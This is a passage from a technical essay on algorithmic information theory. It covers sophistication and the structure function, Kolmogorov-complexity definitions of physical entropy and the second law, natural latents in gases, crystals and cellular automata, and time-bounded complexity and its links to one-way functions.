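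The starting state came from a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a brief seed into a long, patternless string. Adding the generator to the model should therefore produce another drop, leaving only the seed to specify. If a programmer typed a long seed, adding the programmer's favourite keys to the model might produce a further drop. Bédard and Bergeron stress that these models give only upper bounds, and that the true shape of the function is a conjecture.

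Bédard and Bergeron call the position of x in a model its boundary conditions. Someone who wants to understand the gas will stop at the gas rules and treat the starting state as arbitrary, even though the generator would explain that state. They accept that people choose where to stop "somewhat arbitrarily". The structure function may show which models are available, but it does not determine whether the gas or the generator is the subject of study.

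### From a system to a string

The definition applies to strings, so its objectivity depends partly on how a physical system is turned into a string. In Bédard and Bergeron's account, a measuring device interacts with the system and then with a computer or person that stores the result as bits. The string depends on the device, the surroundings, the level of detail, the coding convention and the scientist's ideas about what to measure. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, whose "effective complexity" is essentially the same as sophistication, wanted to discard these sources of arbitrariness. Bédard and Bergeron keep them because part of the skill of science is finding measurements that reveal features nobody has yet understood.

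They argue that the string is objective anyway, because some real process produced it. If a dishonest scientist makes up the data, a good enough analysis will model the scientist's brain. This is a fair defence of the claim that the structure function is a fact about the record, but it doesn't show that emergence is a fact about the system the record is supposed to describe.

Some of the choices barely matter, such as whether the scanner stores the image by rows or by columns. Vereshchagin and Shen show that two encodings have nearly the same structure function if short programs that always halt can convert each into the other. But a different scanner might divide the image into blocks of 100 pixels and record only the majority colour of each. The flipped pixels would almost never change the result, except at the edges of the drawing. The record would have 10,000 pixels and hardly any noise,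 and no program could recover the original image from it. The two scanners' records have different structure functions, and the definition gives no way to compare them. An observer who already knows the outline would also get a different function, because the outline model would then take almost no bits to describe.

Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, define emergence relative to an observer. Their observer is a system that can compute and has a formal theory, and an observation is an interaction in which the observer and the observed system disturb each other. Behaviour is emergent for an observer if it contains algorithmic information that the observer cannot reduce to what is already known about the system. They call this observer-dependent emergence, and prove that it depends on the observer's theory but is robust to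 the programming language, the method of measurement, errors in the observation and the resources needed to process it.

They also define asymptotically observer-independent emergence, in which the amount of emergent information grows without limit and so quickly that it eventually outpaces every formal theory. Abrahão and Zenil show that a model of evolution and a model of a growing network have this property. However, a particular observer may be able to explain any finite stretch of such a system's behaviour, so the definition cannot make emergence in one finite image independent of the observer. Moreover, Bédard and Bergeron look for regularities that shorten a description, whereas Abrahão and Zenil look for information that a theory does not provide. Still, Abrahão and Zenil's result suggests that an observer's prior knowledge is harder to remove from a definition of emergence than the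 observer's choice of language.

### The drawing disappears

The set of images near the clean drawing is not the minimal sufficient statistic, because a simpler set does as well. A program of about 82,800 bits can print the noisy image by making the drawing and flipping the listed pixels, and it would finish in far fewer than a trillion steps on an ordinary computer. Let W be the set of all images that programs of at most this length can print within a trillion steps. A short program can list W by running each candidate for a trillion steps and keeping the results. (This would take an absurdly long time, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.) W has at most about 2^82,800 members, so the two-part description of the noisy image using W is also about 82,800 bits long. But W itself might take only a hundred bits or so to describe, compared with 2,000 for the set of images near the drawing.

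So the image's sophistication is close to zero, and its minimal sufficient statistic contains no information about the drawing. The true structure function drops almost immediately to about 82,800 bits, then declines by one bit for each bit added to the model's complexity. The set of images near the drawing lies on this slope, but so do many other sets. For example, we could use 2,000 bits to specify some of the flipped pixels and leave the drawing unspecified. This model would have the same complexity and size as the one based on the drawing, but share no information with it.

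Bédard and Bergeron use the same construction in an appendix to turn a program with a known running time into a two-part description. The construction probably undermines their own example, because the simulation also ran quickly. The set of everything that equally short programs can print in the same time is likely to beat the gas rules, unless the rules are so simple that the difference is lost in the constants. If the set does beat them, the drops for the gas and the generator would not appear in the true function.

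### Information about the halting problem

The drawing could still be the minimal sufficient statistic if no program of nearly minimal length printed the image quickly. Every such program would have to run longer than any time one could specify in fewer than about 2,000 bits. Strings like this exist, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that nobody can show that any specific string has high sophistication. The running times of the best programs for such strings grow faster than any computable function of the strings' sophistication.

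A running time this long contains information about the halting problem, the problem of deciding which programs eventually stop. Anyone who knew it could run all sufficiently short programs for that many steps and conclude that those still running would never halt. Vereshchagin and Shen make this precise with the number Ω_m, which counts the strings of complexity at most m. Writing Ω_m down takes about m bits, and no description of it is much shorter. Someone who has Ω_m can run all programs of length at most m until they have produced that many different strings, and then knows that no new ones will appear.

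They prove that, for any i up to the string's length, either the string has a good model of at most i bits or it shares at least i bits of information with these counts, up to logarithmic slack. If the noisy image had a sophistication of 2,000 bits, it would therefore contain about 2,000 bits of information about the halting problem, which seems very unlikely for a scanned drawing.

The minimal model would contain little else. Vereshchagin and Shen consider a program that lists all strings of complexity at most m as it finds them, and cut the list into blocks. The block that contains x is a model of x. For any model of x, some such block is at least as good, and a short program can compute the block from the model. A block with a complexity of i bits contains the same information as Ω_i. If the structure function drops steeply at the minimal sufficient statistic, that statistic contains the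 same information as a block, and therefore as Ω_i.

Suppose one image shows a cat and another a boat, and both structure functions drop steeply to a minimal sufficient statistic of 2,000 bits. Then a short program could compute either model from the other. Vereshchagin and Shen describe the same problem with old sound recordings. They had hoped the minimal sufficient statistic would be the original sound without the dust and scratches, but two different recordings could yield the same information, which they write "looks like a failure."

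Bédard and Bergeron reply that two recordings should share information because they have a common origin. If the shared information is about the halting problem, it would reflect the very long computation that produced both. They admit that a universe 14 billion years old seems far too young for such a computation. The information might instead have been present in the initial state of the universe, or natural systems might have only models that don't require such long computations. The last possibility seems most plausible, but then the problem of the disappearing drawing applies to nearly everything we observe.

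This has some mathematical support. Vereshchagin and Shen also show that the n-bit strings with no good model of at most α bits have a total weight of at most 2^(−α) under the universal semimeasure, up to a factor that is a power of n. Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*, avoids grouping strings by length, which he considers partly arbitrary. In his version, among objects at least as complex as our image, those with no good model of at most 1% of their own complexity have a total weight of at most about 2^(−828), up to a constant factor. These results show that random programs hardly ever print such objects. They don't settle whether the actual world contains them, a question Vereshchagin and Shen call philosophical.

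### Programs that always halt

Nikolay Vereshchagin proposed ruling out the halting-problem models by restricting how a model can be obtained from the data. A model S of x is strong if a short program turns x into S and also halts on every other input. The set of images near the drawing passes this test if a simple rule produces the drawing from its description. A program can then take any image, try every description of the right length, find the drawing that fits best and list the images near it, and it will always halt.

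The blocks generally fail the test. To find the block containing a given string, a program has to wait for that string to appear in the list. If the string's complexity is greater than m, it never appears, and the program runs forever. Vereshchagin and Shen describe a theorem by Alexey Milovanov that gives an example where the test works as intended. The string in the example has a highly sophisticated first half and a random second half. The set of all strings with the same first half is a strong model, since a program only has to copy that half. No block of about the same complexity and size is strong.

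The repair is only partial. In Milovanov's example, the accepted model and a rejected block of the same complexity and size have essentially the same information in the ordinary sense, and the sophisticated first half is full of information about the halting problem. The test rejects only a particular way of obtaining that information. Some strings, which Vereshchagin and Shen call strange, have no strong minimal sufficient statistic. For example, some 900,000-bit strings have a complexity of 600,000 bits and a sufficient model of 300,000 bits. But if one allows only models that an always-halting program of up to 300,000 bits can compute from the string, every model simpler than 600,000 bits gives a two-part description of about 900,000 bits, which is no shorter than the string itself.

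The repair doesn't recover the drawing either, because W is also a strong model. A short program can ignore its input and print W every time.

Vereshchagin and Shen also consider allowing only certain kinds of set, such as Hamming balls. A Hamming ball consists of all the strings that differ from some central string in at most a given number of bits. This restriction suits the noisy image very well because it excludes W but allows the set of images within 10,000 pixels of the clean drawing. As long as no simpler drawing is about as close to the noisy image, the clean drawing becomes the centre of the simplest sufficient model. This result depends on deciding in advance that noise consists of flipped pixels.

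A poor choice of which sets to allow as models can hide structure that is easy to describe. Vereshchagin and Shen construct a simple set of strings spread out so evenly that any Hamming ball of a certain size contains only a few of them. The set itself is an excellent model for a typical member, but no Hamming ball is a good one.

Banerjee (2026), in *Orbits as Strong Models*, finds the same trade-off with symmetries. Strong models are essentially the classes of simple partitions of the set of all strings. Banerjee studies partitions that put two strings in the same class if some transformation from a chosen group turns one into the other. When only linear transformations are allowed, some strings whose ordinary sophistication is close to zero need a model almost as complex as the string itself. Banerjee shows that any collection of symmetries small enough to search will miss some simple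 structure, so a string may still have a simple model of another kind when a search fails.

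## A gas in a box: entropy and temperature without an ensemble

The standard physical example of abstraction is a gas. For most purposes, a few macrovariables, such as temperature and volume, are enough to predict what the gas will do, without the positions and momenta of its roughly 10²³ particles. The usual explanation starts from an ensemble, a probability distribution over the detailed states (microstates) the gas might be in. But any particular gas is in only one microstate, and in a deterministic world it could not have been in another. Since the 1980s, physicists and computer scientists have used Kolmogorov complexity to define an entropy for that one microstate.

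### From ensembles to single states

Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy is log W, where W is the number of microstates with the same large-scale properties. A microstate therefore has no entropy until someone decides which microstates to group it with. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2025) credit the physicist Charles Bennett with an alternative. In *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982), he defined the entropy of a microstate x as its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x).

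Bennett thought of data as fuel. Letting the bits of a memory full of zeros become random can convert heat from the surroundings into work, up to k_B T ln 2 per bit, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A memory that holds the first million binary digits of π can yield nearly as much work. The digits look random, but a reversible computer can undo the calculation that produces them and leave almost nothing but zeros. This memory has almost no entropy by Bennett's definition, but a formula based on the frequencies of 0 and 1 would give it nearly the maximum entropy, wrongly implying that it is useless as fuel.

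Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, applied the idea to a gas. Divide the space of positions and momenta into small cells, and write 1 for each cell that contains a particle and 0 for each empty one. The microstate is now a string. For a typical state of N particles, Zurek finds

K ≈ N log(V/(N ΔV)) + (3/2) N log(m k_B T/Δp²),

where V is the volume of the gas, m is the mass of a particle, and ΔV and Δp are the resolution of the grid in position and momentum. The first term counts the bits that locate the particles, and the second counts the bits that give their momenta. This is the Sackur–Tetrode equation, which physicists had derived from ensembles.

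The first logarithm contains N because the particles are identical. Suppose a partition divides the gas in half. If the string listed the particles by number, removing the partition would add one bit per particle, to specify which half each one is in, although nothing physical has changed. Listing the particles in order of position and recording only the gaps between them saves those bits.

Zurek does not think that complexity should replace the ensemble entirely. An observer running an engine has only some data d about the gas, and Zurek defines the physical entropy as

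H_d + K(d),

where H_d is the Shannon entropy of the microstates given d. The second term is the cost of keeping records. The observer has to erase d before the next cycle, and by a principle due to Rolf Landauer, erasing a bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. Compressing d first reduces the cost to K(d) bits.

For example, suppose 1,000 small boxes each hold one particle. An observer who finds out which half of its box each particle is in removes 1,000 bits of missing information. If the arrangement is typical, a record of it takes about 1,000 bits, so the physical entropy stays the same and the observer gains nothing overall. If all the particles are on the left, the record compresses to a few bits. The physical entropy then falls by nearly 1,000 bits, and the observer can get the corresponding work by letting the particles push pistons.

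### Cells and their volumes

H_d still depends on probabilities and on what the observer happened to measure. Péter Gács removed both by fixing a coarse-graining in advance. If x is a cell and π(x) is its volume in the space of positions and momenta, the algorithmic entropy of any state in the cell is

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x).

The first term is the information needed to identify the cell, and the second measures the detail that the cell leaves out.

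Ebtekar and Hutter use cells of two sizes. A macroscopic cell contains all the states with the same macrovariables. Even a hundred macrovariables, each to a dozen significant figures, take only a few thousand bits to describe, so S(x) is almost exactly log π(x), which is Boltzmann's entropy. We get a mesoscopic cell by rounding the position and momentum of every particle to a fine precision. These cells all have the same volume, so if we take that volume as the unit, log π(x) is zero and S(x) equals K(x).

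The two sizes agree for nearly all states, except those with a regularity that the macrovariables miss, such as the memory full of digits of π. Splitting a cell into 2^k equal parts reduces log π by k, but a typical part takes k more bits to identify, so the sum of the two terms stays about the same. Boltzmann's formula includes only the first term, so its value falls by k. *The Boltzmann Entropy and Randomness Tests* (2026) gives as the main advantage of the coarse-grained algorithmic entropy that different coarse-grainings yield approximations to the same fine-grained quantity.

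The definition therefore needs neither a prior choice of macrovariables nor an ensemble. Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate the difference from ensemble entropy with a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Afterwards, the robot can do either a full charge's worth of work or none, and the algorithmic entropy of its actual state reflects which. The ensemble entropy is halfway between those of a full and an empty battery, which wrongly suggests that the robot can do half a charge's worth of work.

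They also consider a distribution that puts all its weight on one complex state, as the true distribution would in a world with one history. Its Shannon entropy is zero, which suggests that someone could reset the system to a standard state without doing any work. But that person would need to know the state, and algorithmic entropy counts the bits needed to store that knowledge in a brain or a computer, which are as many as the state itself takes up.

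Zurek worried that the grid might reintroduce an observer's choices. The grid's resolution is not a serious problem, because comparisons between states on the same grid are still meaningful and quantum mechanics sets a natural smallest cell. The shape of the cells matters more, because one could deform the grid along with the gas so that the coarse-grained entropy never rose. Zurek counts the description of the grid as part of the message, which makes the message too long for such contrived grids. The choice of computer is then the main source of arbitrariness.

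Ebtekar and Hutter estimate how much a system's entropy depends on the choice of computer. One bit of entropy is 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. They assume that translating between two programming languages takes a 12 GiB program in each direction, or about 10¹¹ bits, which is much longer than any practical interpreter they know of. Even then, the entropy of any system would differ between the two languages by at most 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. If the microstate of a gas takes 10²⁵ bits, its entropy is about 96 joules per kelvin, so the difference is at most one part in 10¹⁴. The estimate is for realistic processors and does not cover machines built to favour particular strings.

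*Algorithmic Entropy and Landauer's Principle Link Microscopic System Behaviour to the Thermodynamic Entropy* dismisses the machine-dependent constant on different grounds, arguing that only differences in entropy matter. That would be enough if changing the machine shifted every complexity by the same amount. But the invariance theorem only bounds the shift, which can vary from string to string, so the numerical estimate is the better argument.

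### The second law for a single state

Under a deterministic, reversible law, entropy hardly changes. A program for the present state, combined with the law and the elapsed time, gives a program for the later state, and the present state can be computed from the later one in the same way. The complexities of the two states therefore differ by at most the number of bits needed to specify the law and the time. Any duration up to the age of the universe takes at most 219 bits, even in units of the Planck time (about 10⁻⁴³ seconds). Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf had interpreted the second law as a consequence of the initial state being independent of the dynamical law. Ebtekar and Hutter accept the inequality behind this but note that the entropy could rise by no more than the complexity of the law. For any law people could write down, that is far too little to matter physically.

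A substantial rise needs randomness, which in classical physics comes from coarse-graining. A cell contains many exact states, which move to different cells. Ebtekar and Hutter assume that the coarse-graining is Markovian, meaning that the chance of moving from cell x to cell y depends only on x, not on earlier cells. This chance, written P(y|x), equals the fraction of x's volume that ends up in y.

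For cells of equal volume, the second law has a short proof. The fractions that leave x add up to 1. The laws of mechanics preserve volume, so the fractions that enter y also add up to 1. Given y, a code can therefore identify the previous cell x with about log 1/P(y|x) bits, so

K(x,y) ≤ K(y) + log 1/P(y|x).

By the chain rule, K(x,y) is also K(x) + K(y|x*). Combining the two gives

K(x) − K(y) ≤ log 1/P(y|x) − K(y|x*).

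If the entropy falls by c bits or more in going from x to y, P(y|x) must therefore be at most 2^(−c) · 2^(−K(y|x*)). The sum of 2^(−K(y|x*)) over all cells y is at most 1, because programs are self-delimiting. So the probability that the entropy falls by c bits or more is at most about 2^(−c), whatever the starting cell.

This proof treats P as known. In the full theorem, the law has a short description on the reference machine and the elapsed time counts as extra information. For any two times s and t, with s earlier, the probability is greater than 1 − δ that

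S(x_s) − S(x_t) ≤ K(t − s) + log 1/δ, up to a constant.

If δ is 2^(−1000), the permitted fall is about 1,200 bits, or 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin. The theorem holds for systems far from equilibrium, and it allows the very rare returns to low entropy that mechanics predicts.

Ebtekar and Hutter argue that the incomputability of K is an advantage here. Suppose we replaced K with a measure K′ for which a program could prove large lower bounds. A short program could then search for a string x with a high K′ and print it. A machine holding x could run this program to make a second copy, use the copy to erase the original reversibly, and then run the program backwards to remove the copy. K′ would drop from a large value to almost nothing without rising anywhere else, so it could not obey a second law.

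### Where probability remains

The second law still mentions probability, and a model that Ebtekar and Hutter adapt from earlier work shows where that probability comes from. In a simple case of the model, 1,000 numbered particles sit on a ring of a million sites, and each has an endless list of hidden binary digits. At every step, each particle reads its next digit, staying put for a 0 and moving one site clockwise for a 1. The digit then moves to a second list, which stores the digits already read. The rule is deterministic, and the second list makes it possible to run the rule backwards. If all the particles start at one site, their positions take a few dozen bits to describe. After many trillions of steps, their positions typically take about 20,000 bits to describe.

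Ebtekar and Hutter choose the hidden digits at random, independently of one another and of the particles' positions. This gives the transition probabilities and the probability δ of an exception. For a real gas, the corresponding assumption is that the exact state is like a point picked at random from its cell, uniformly by volume. So the theory still needs something like an ensemble inside each cell, though not one over cells.

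Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, reach a similar point by a different approach. They explain irreversibility by the algorithmic randomness of the particles' trajectories. They define that randomness relative to a probability measure on the space of trajectories, so an individual trajectory can be random in their sense only once someone has supplied the measure.

In the ring model, one can replace the probabilities with an assumption about individual strings. Let x be the positions at the start and r the digits that the particles will read, and let x′ and r′ be the positions and the same stretch of digits after the particles have read them. Because the rule is reversible, the pairs (x,r) and (x′,r′) have the same complexity, apart from the bits needed for the elapsed time. Suppose that r cannot be shortened even by someone who has x. Then

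K(x) + len(r) ≈ K(x,r) ≈ K(x′,r′) ≤ K(x′) + len(r′).

Since r and r′ have the same length, K(x′) is at least K(x), up to logarithmic slack. If knowing x shortens the description of r by d bits, the entropy can fall by at most about d bits. Ebtekar and Hutter similarly remark that when coin tosses drive the dynamics, the important condition is that the tosses are independent of the state.

Janzing and Schölkopf needed this premise for their causal diagrams, where the inputs to different objects share no information. It also distinguishes the past from the future, because it fails when we run the ring backwards. The digits the particles then read share about 20,000 bits with their positions, so the particles gather at one site again. Like the independence of the flaws in the carpets, the assumption is about how the world began and doesn't involve probabilities, though a world with a simple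 initial state may not satisfy it.

The argument also assumes a volume measure and the Markov property. The volume measure is not a probability distribution, but it determines both log π(x) and the fractions P(y|x). It has a good claim to be objective, because the laws of mechanics preserve it. The Markov assumption is harder to justify, and it is still an open problem which real systems satisfy it even approximately. It is closely related to natural latents, because the past and the future of a Markov process are independent given the present cell. The present cell therefore satisfies the mediation condition, with the past and the future as the two parts. Ebtekar and Hutter start from cells that have this property and do not explain how to find them.

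### The size of a temperature

Algorithmic entropy neither needs macrovariables nor supplies them. Ebtekar and Hutter mention that one could look for the set of states that best describes x, which is the approach of algorithmic statistics. A different test, from the theory of natural latents, is whether the temperature is what two parts of the gas have in common. Neither Ebtekar and Hutter nor Wentworth and Lorell apply the string version of this test to a gas, but a rough calculation is possible.

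When a gas of N particles is divided into two halves, random motion makes their temperatures differ by a relative amount of about 1/√N. If the rough magnitude of the temperature is already known, stating it to this precision takes log₂ √N = ½ log₂ N bits. For 10²³ particles, the value the two halves share is about 38 bits long.

Under the theorem from the bar, one observer's latent can lack about ε + ε′ + log K(x) bits of another's. Suppose that each particle takes 100 bits to record, so that the whole microstate takes 10²⁵ bits, the logarithm of which is about 83. Then even if both latents are perfect and the logarithm's coefficient is only 1, the second observer's latent can lack up to 83 bits of the first's, but the whole summary is only 38 bits long. The theorem is therefore trivial here, as it was for the position of the water bottle, because it would hold even if the second observer's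 latent were empty.

A larger gas does not help, because the temperature takes half of log₂ N bits and the slack is about log₂ N + 7 bits, which is always more than twice as many. Adding the density, which the two halves also share to about one part in √N, brings the summary to 76 bits, still less than the 83 bits of slack. The proof also uses the chain rule several times, so the true error is probably a multiple of 83 bits.

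Temperature matters a great deal for compressing a gas, since a code that assumes a temperature 10% too high wastes about 10²¹ bits on the momenta. A theory based on compression still has trouble with temperature, because a latent with the wrong temperature, or with none, does not require such a code. The remainder for each half can state the correct temperature in 38 bits, and the rest of the description is then as short as before. Leaving the temperature out of the latent therefore adds only the 38 bits needed to state it a second time.

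Bédard and Bergeron judge temperature by a different standard, which they take from the philosophers David Wallace and Daniel Dennett. By this standard, a pattern is real if theories that include it are more useful, explain more or predict better. Temperature easily passes, but the test doesn't depend on how many bits it takes to write the temperature down.

### Reducing the error

Treating the size of the system as background knowledge hardly reduces the slack. If both observers know the number of particles and the volume, these no longer count as shared information, but the complexity of the gas, K(x), also depends on its temperature. Warming the gas by 1% adds about 2 × 10²¹ bits, so K(x) still takes dozens of bits to specify. If the temperature is also background knowledge, the observers can predict K(x) to within a few bits, but the latent has nothing left to summarise.

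A sharper error term improves this limit. The error term in the chain rule is the number of bits needed to specify K(x) to someone who has only x, which can be up to about log K(x). For a typical gas, that person needs far fewer, because they can count the particles in x, add up the energies, and calculate how many states have the same totals. The logarithm of that number of states, plus the number of bits needed to state the totals, is K(x) to within a few bits. K(x) falls more than c bits below this estimate for only about one state in 2^c. With the sharper error term, the short proof of the theorem gives a limit of roughly ε + 2ε′ plus a constant, without the extra 83 bits.

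This reply works for typical states, but it doesn't remove the constant, which depends on the reference machine. Nobody has calculated the constant, and it could easily be more than 38 bits. The translators in Ebtekar and Hutter's estimate are negligible next to 10²⁵ bits, but they are nearly three billion times as long as the temperature's description. That description eventually outgrows any constant as the gas gets larger, but very slowly, because doubling its length requires squaring the number of particles.

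Dividing the gas into more pieces makes the tolerance less of a problem. With 1,000 pieces of 10²⁰ particles each, the shared temperature is 33 bits long. If the latent leaves it out, the description must repeat it in every piece, which wastes about 33,000 bits. A latent without the temperature therefore fails mediation even if ε is 1,000 bits. But comparing each piece adds its own constant, so the constant does not average out.

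The most convincing reply is to choose objects that share much more information. When a bacterium divides, both daughter cells receive a copy of its DNA. A genome of five million base pairs takes up to 10 million bits to describe. Even if the full microstate of a cell takes 10¹³ bits, the slack is only about 43 bits, and 100,000 times that would still be less than half the genome. Either cell alone determines the genome, except for copying errors, which take about 25 bits each to correct. The genome is therefore a large part of any natural latent of the two cells, and by the theorem, any good mediator contains nearly all of it.

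The two halves of a crystal can also share a lot of information, but only if the crystal has defects. The halves of a perfect lattice share only the few numbers that give its spacing and orientation, which is not much more than the halves of a gas share. But if a million line-shaped defects run through a one-centimetre crystal and the crystal is cut across them, each half shows where the lines meet the cut. The face has about 10¹⁵ atomic sites, so describing the pattern takes around 30 million bits, compared with a slack of about 80. Two crystals that grew separately would have no such pattern in common.

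So the theorem applies well to genomes and defects, where copying or physical continuity has put the same large amount of detail in two places. It is less useful for temperature, which is one of the few numbers that remain after noise has erased nearly everything else. The more noise erases, the less information the observers share, and the less the theorem guarantees about their agreement.

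## A world generated by a short program: what limits on computation change

The gas calculations assumed that no program much shorter than 10²⁵ bits could reproduce the gas's microstate. That may be false in a deterministic world. If the law and the starting state are both simple, one short program generates the entire history, including everything that looks like noise. A box of gas would then have an algorithmic entropy of perhaps a few thousand bits. Two carpets woven from unrelated designs would share most of their information, because the same program would produce both sets of flaws. An observer could discover this only by finding the program, and Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how long that would take.

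### A thousand bits and a billion steps

An elementary cellular automaton is a simple example of such a world. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together at every step. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.

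Start with a row of 0s, except for 992 adjacent cells filled in by coin tosses. The rule and the starting pattern take 1,000 bits. A program that has them needs only the number of steps, t, to work out the row at that time, so

K(xₜ) ≤ 1,000 + log t + 2 log log t, up to a constant.

After a billion steps the pattern has spread over about two billion cells, and much of it looks random. Its complexity is still at most about 1,040 bits, plus the constant. If we cut the row into 2,000 regions of a million cells each, 11 bits are enough to identify one. Each region therefore has a complexity of at most about 1,051 bits.

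### The program as a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their conditions to a world like this, but the calculation is short. For eight regions from the disordered part of the row, let the latent P consist of the rule, the starting pattern and the time, which together take 1,040 bits. Given P, each region needs only its 11-bit address, so describing all eight takes 1,040 + 8 × 11 = 1,128 bits. If the regions contain enough information to determine P, this total is close to the minimum and P satisfies mediation.

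Describing one region through P takes 1,051 bits. P satisfies redundancy if this is close to the region's own complexity, and by the chain rule that amounts to asking whether the region determines P:

K(P|xᵢ) = K(P) + K(xᵢ|P) − K(xᵢ) ≤ 1,051 − K(xᵢ), up to logarithmic slack.

The program is the natural latent when every region is about as complex as the program. This is very likely for rule 30, though the counting argument below doesn't prove it. There are about 2^1,051 combinations of pattern, time and address, but 2^1,000,000 possible regions. If the rule scatters its results as a random function would, two different combinations will almost never produce the same region. An observer with unlimited time could try every combination until one produced the region they had seen, and would then know the whole row.

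The result depends on the rule. If a cell becomes 1 whenever it or a neighbour is 1, the pattern grows into a solid block. The regions inside the block are all 1s, so P fails redundancy by about 1,000 bits. A rule that only shifts the row would leave the pattern intact in one or two regions and the rest blank. In both cases, some regions contain almost no information about the starting row, so a natural latent can contain almost nothing.

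An actual observer would use a different summary. Under rule 54, for instance, small patterns called gliders travel along the row and change in regular ways when they collide. To predict the row, an observer would list the kinds of glider, their speeds and the results of their collisions, or would settle for averages such as the fraction of cells that are 1. The list of gliders might fill many pages, but a short program could compile it from the rule by running every small pattern and noting which ones travel, so the list's Kolmogorov complexity is at most that of the rule plus a constant. Anyone who has P gets no further information from the list, and an observer with unlimited time has no reason to have one.

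This whole universe takes only about 1,000 bits to describe, which would fit into a tiny fraction of a cell's DNA. Wentworth's reply on AXRP that a person has too few atoms to encode the rest of the universe therefore also fails here. A state can have low entropy for its size and still take an enormous number of bits to describe, so the low-entropy beginning Filan suggested does not by itself imply a world with such a short description.

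### The same rule with a random start

The next example keeps rule 30 but fills the entire starting row with coin tosses. Each stretch of m cells comes from m + 2 cells in the previous row. The two rightmost of these can take any values, and the rule and the m cells then determine the others one at a time from right to left. Every stretch of m cells therefore has exactly four possible predecessors, and after t steps it has 4ᵗ possible starting rows.

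Suppose the eight regions had a joint description c bits shorter than eight million bits. We could then describe the starting row by giving that description and specifying which of the possible starting rows was the real one. Because every outcome has the same number of possible starting rows, this would take about c fewer bits than there are starting cells. A sequence of coin tosses almost never has a description that short unless c is small. The eight regions are therefore nearly incompressible as a group and share almost no information.

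| | 992 random cells at the start | Every cell random at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of one region | about 1,051 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |
| Complexity of eight regions together | about 1,128 bits | about 8,000,000 bits |
| Information shared by two regions | about 1,040 bits | almost none |
| Natural latent | the program | empty |

The second column agrees with what Shannon's theory would give for a random start. The notebook page *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that incompressible sequences serve as a model of independent draws from one distribution. If the tosses had been biased and the rule had conserved the number of 1s, the regions would also have shared the density of 1s, a number of about ten bits. Constants would cause the same difficulty for this density as for the temperature of a gas.

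A person shown a region from each world would probably see no difference, because both regions look like coin tosses. But the natural latent determines every cell in one world, while the other has nothing to summarise. The result depends on a fact about the initial state that may not be discoverable by any feasible examination of the regions.

### Computing K and finding the program

This problem arises because K is defined as if every observer had the results of an unlimited search. There are more than 10^298 starting patterns of 992 cells, and running just one of them for a billion steps takes about 10^18 cell updates. The fact that no program can compute K is a separate problem, and it hardly matters here, because whoever set up the automaton already has a good upper bound. Even someone who was told the value of K for a region would learn that a short program exists without learning which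 one.

Kolmogorov proposed a version of his complexity measure with a time limit, as Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) note in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*. The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. A computer can find it by running all short enough programs for t steps, so Kᵗ is computable, although the search takes exponentially long.

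Nobody is likely to find a fast general method for computing Kᵗ. Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that Kᵗ is hard to compute for a noticeable fraction of strings if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs, as multiplying two large primes seems to be. Most modern cryptography depends on such functions, and cryptographers conjecture that they exist.

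The other problem remains because the time limit restricts only how long a program may run, not how long anyone would need to find it. If t allows 10¹⁸ cell updates, the time-bounded complexity of a region in the short-program world is still only about 1,051 bits.

Pseudorandom generators have the same property by design. A generator stretches a random seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. (A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the length.) The million bits can be printed quickly from the seed, so their Kᵗ is only a little over 256, but an efficient observer who lacks the seed can do no better than guess. Such generators exist if one-way functions do.

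### The chain rule under a time limit

The chain rule is the obstacle to rebuilding the theory of natural latents on Kᵗ. The proof for the bar used this rule to describe the same two strings in either order. The easy half of the rule still holds under a time limit, because two fast programs run one after the other are still fast. The proof of the other half relies on a list of everything that has a short enough program, which takes exponentially long to compile.

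One-way functions show that the gap is more than a defect of the proof. Let x be a random string of n bits and let y = f(x), where f is a one-way function that permutes the n-bit strings. Describing x takes about n bits, and y can be computed quickly from x, so the pair also takes about n bits. Describing y first takes about n bits too, because f is a permutation. If the chain rule held, describing x given y would then take at most some multiple of log n further bits. There are only polynomially many programs that short, so one could run each of them on y, apply f to the results, and keep the result that f maps to y. This would invert f efficiently, which is impossible because f is one-way.

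*On Symmetry of Information and Polynomial Time Invertibility* (Longpré and Watanabe, 1995) shows in general that if the chain rule holds under time limits, one-way functions do not exist. It also shows that the rule holds if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Because P = NP is a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions, this left open whether that absence is enough for the rule to hold.

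Hirahara and colleagues closed it for most pairs of strings. They used a version of Kᵗ in which programs can consult a long random string that everyone sees. For this version, one-way functions exist if and only if the chain rule fails for a noticeable fraction of the pairs produced by some efficient random process. The exact condition for the rule to hold is that

Kᵗ(x,y) ≥ Kᵗ(x|y) + Kᵗ(y) − log t

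for nearly all pairs from every such process, once t is large enough.

The same paper has another result on whether K fairly measures what observers can do. Suppose no one-way functions are secure against attackers whose running time grows slightly faster than any power of the input length. Then, for nearly all strings from an efficient random process, a version of time-bounded complexity for randomised programs is close to K, and an efficient procedure finds the short programs. Unlimited search would therefore give little advantage on average. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) extends the equivalence between one-way functions and failures of the chain rule to ordinary polynomial time for randomised programs. All these results concern averages over a distribution of strings, so they don't establish what holds for any individual pair.

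### Two latents that one observer cannot translate

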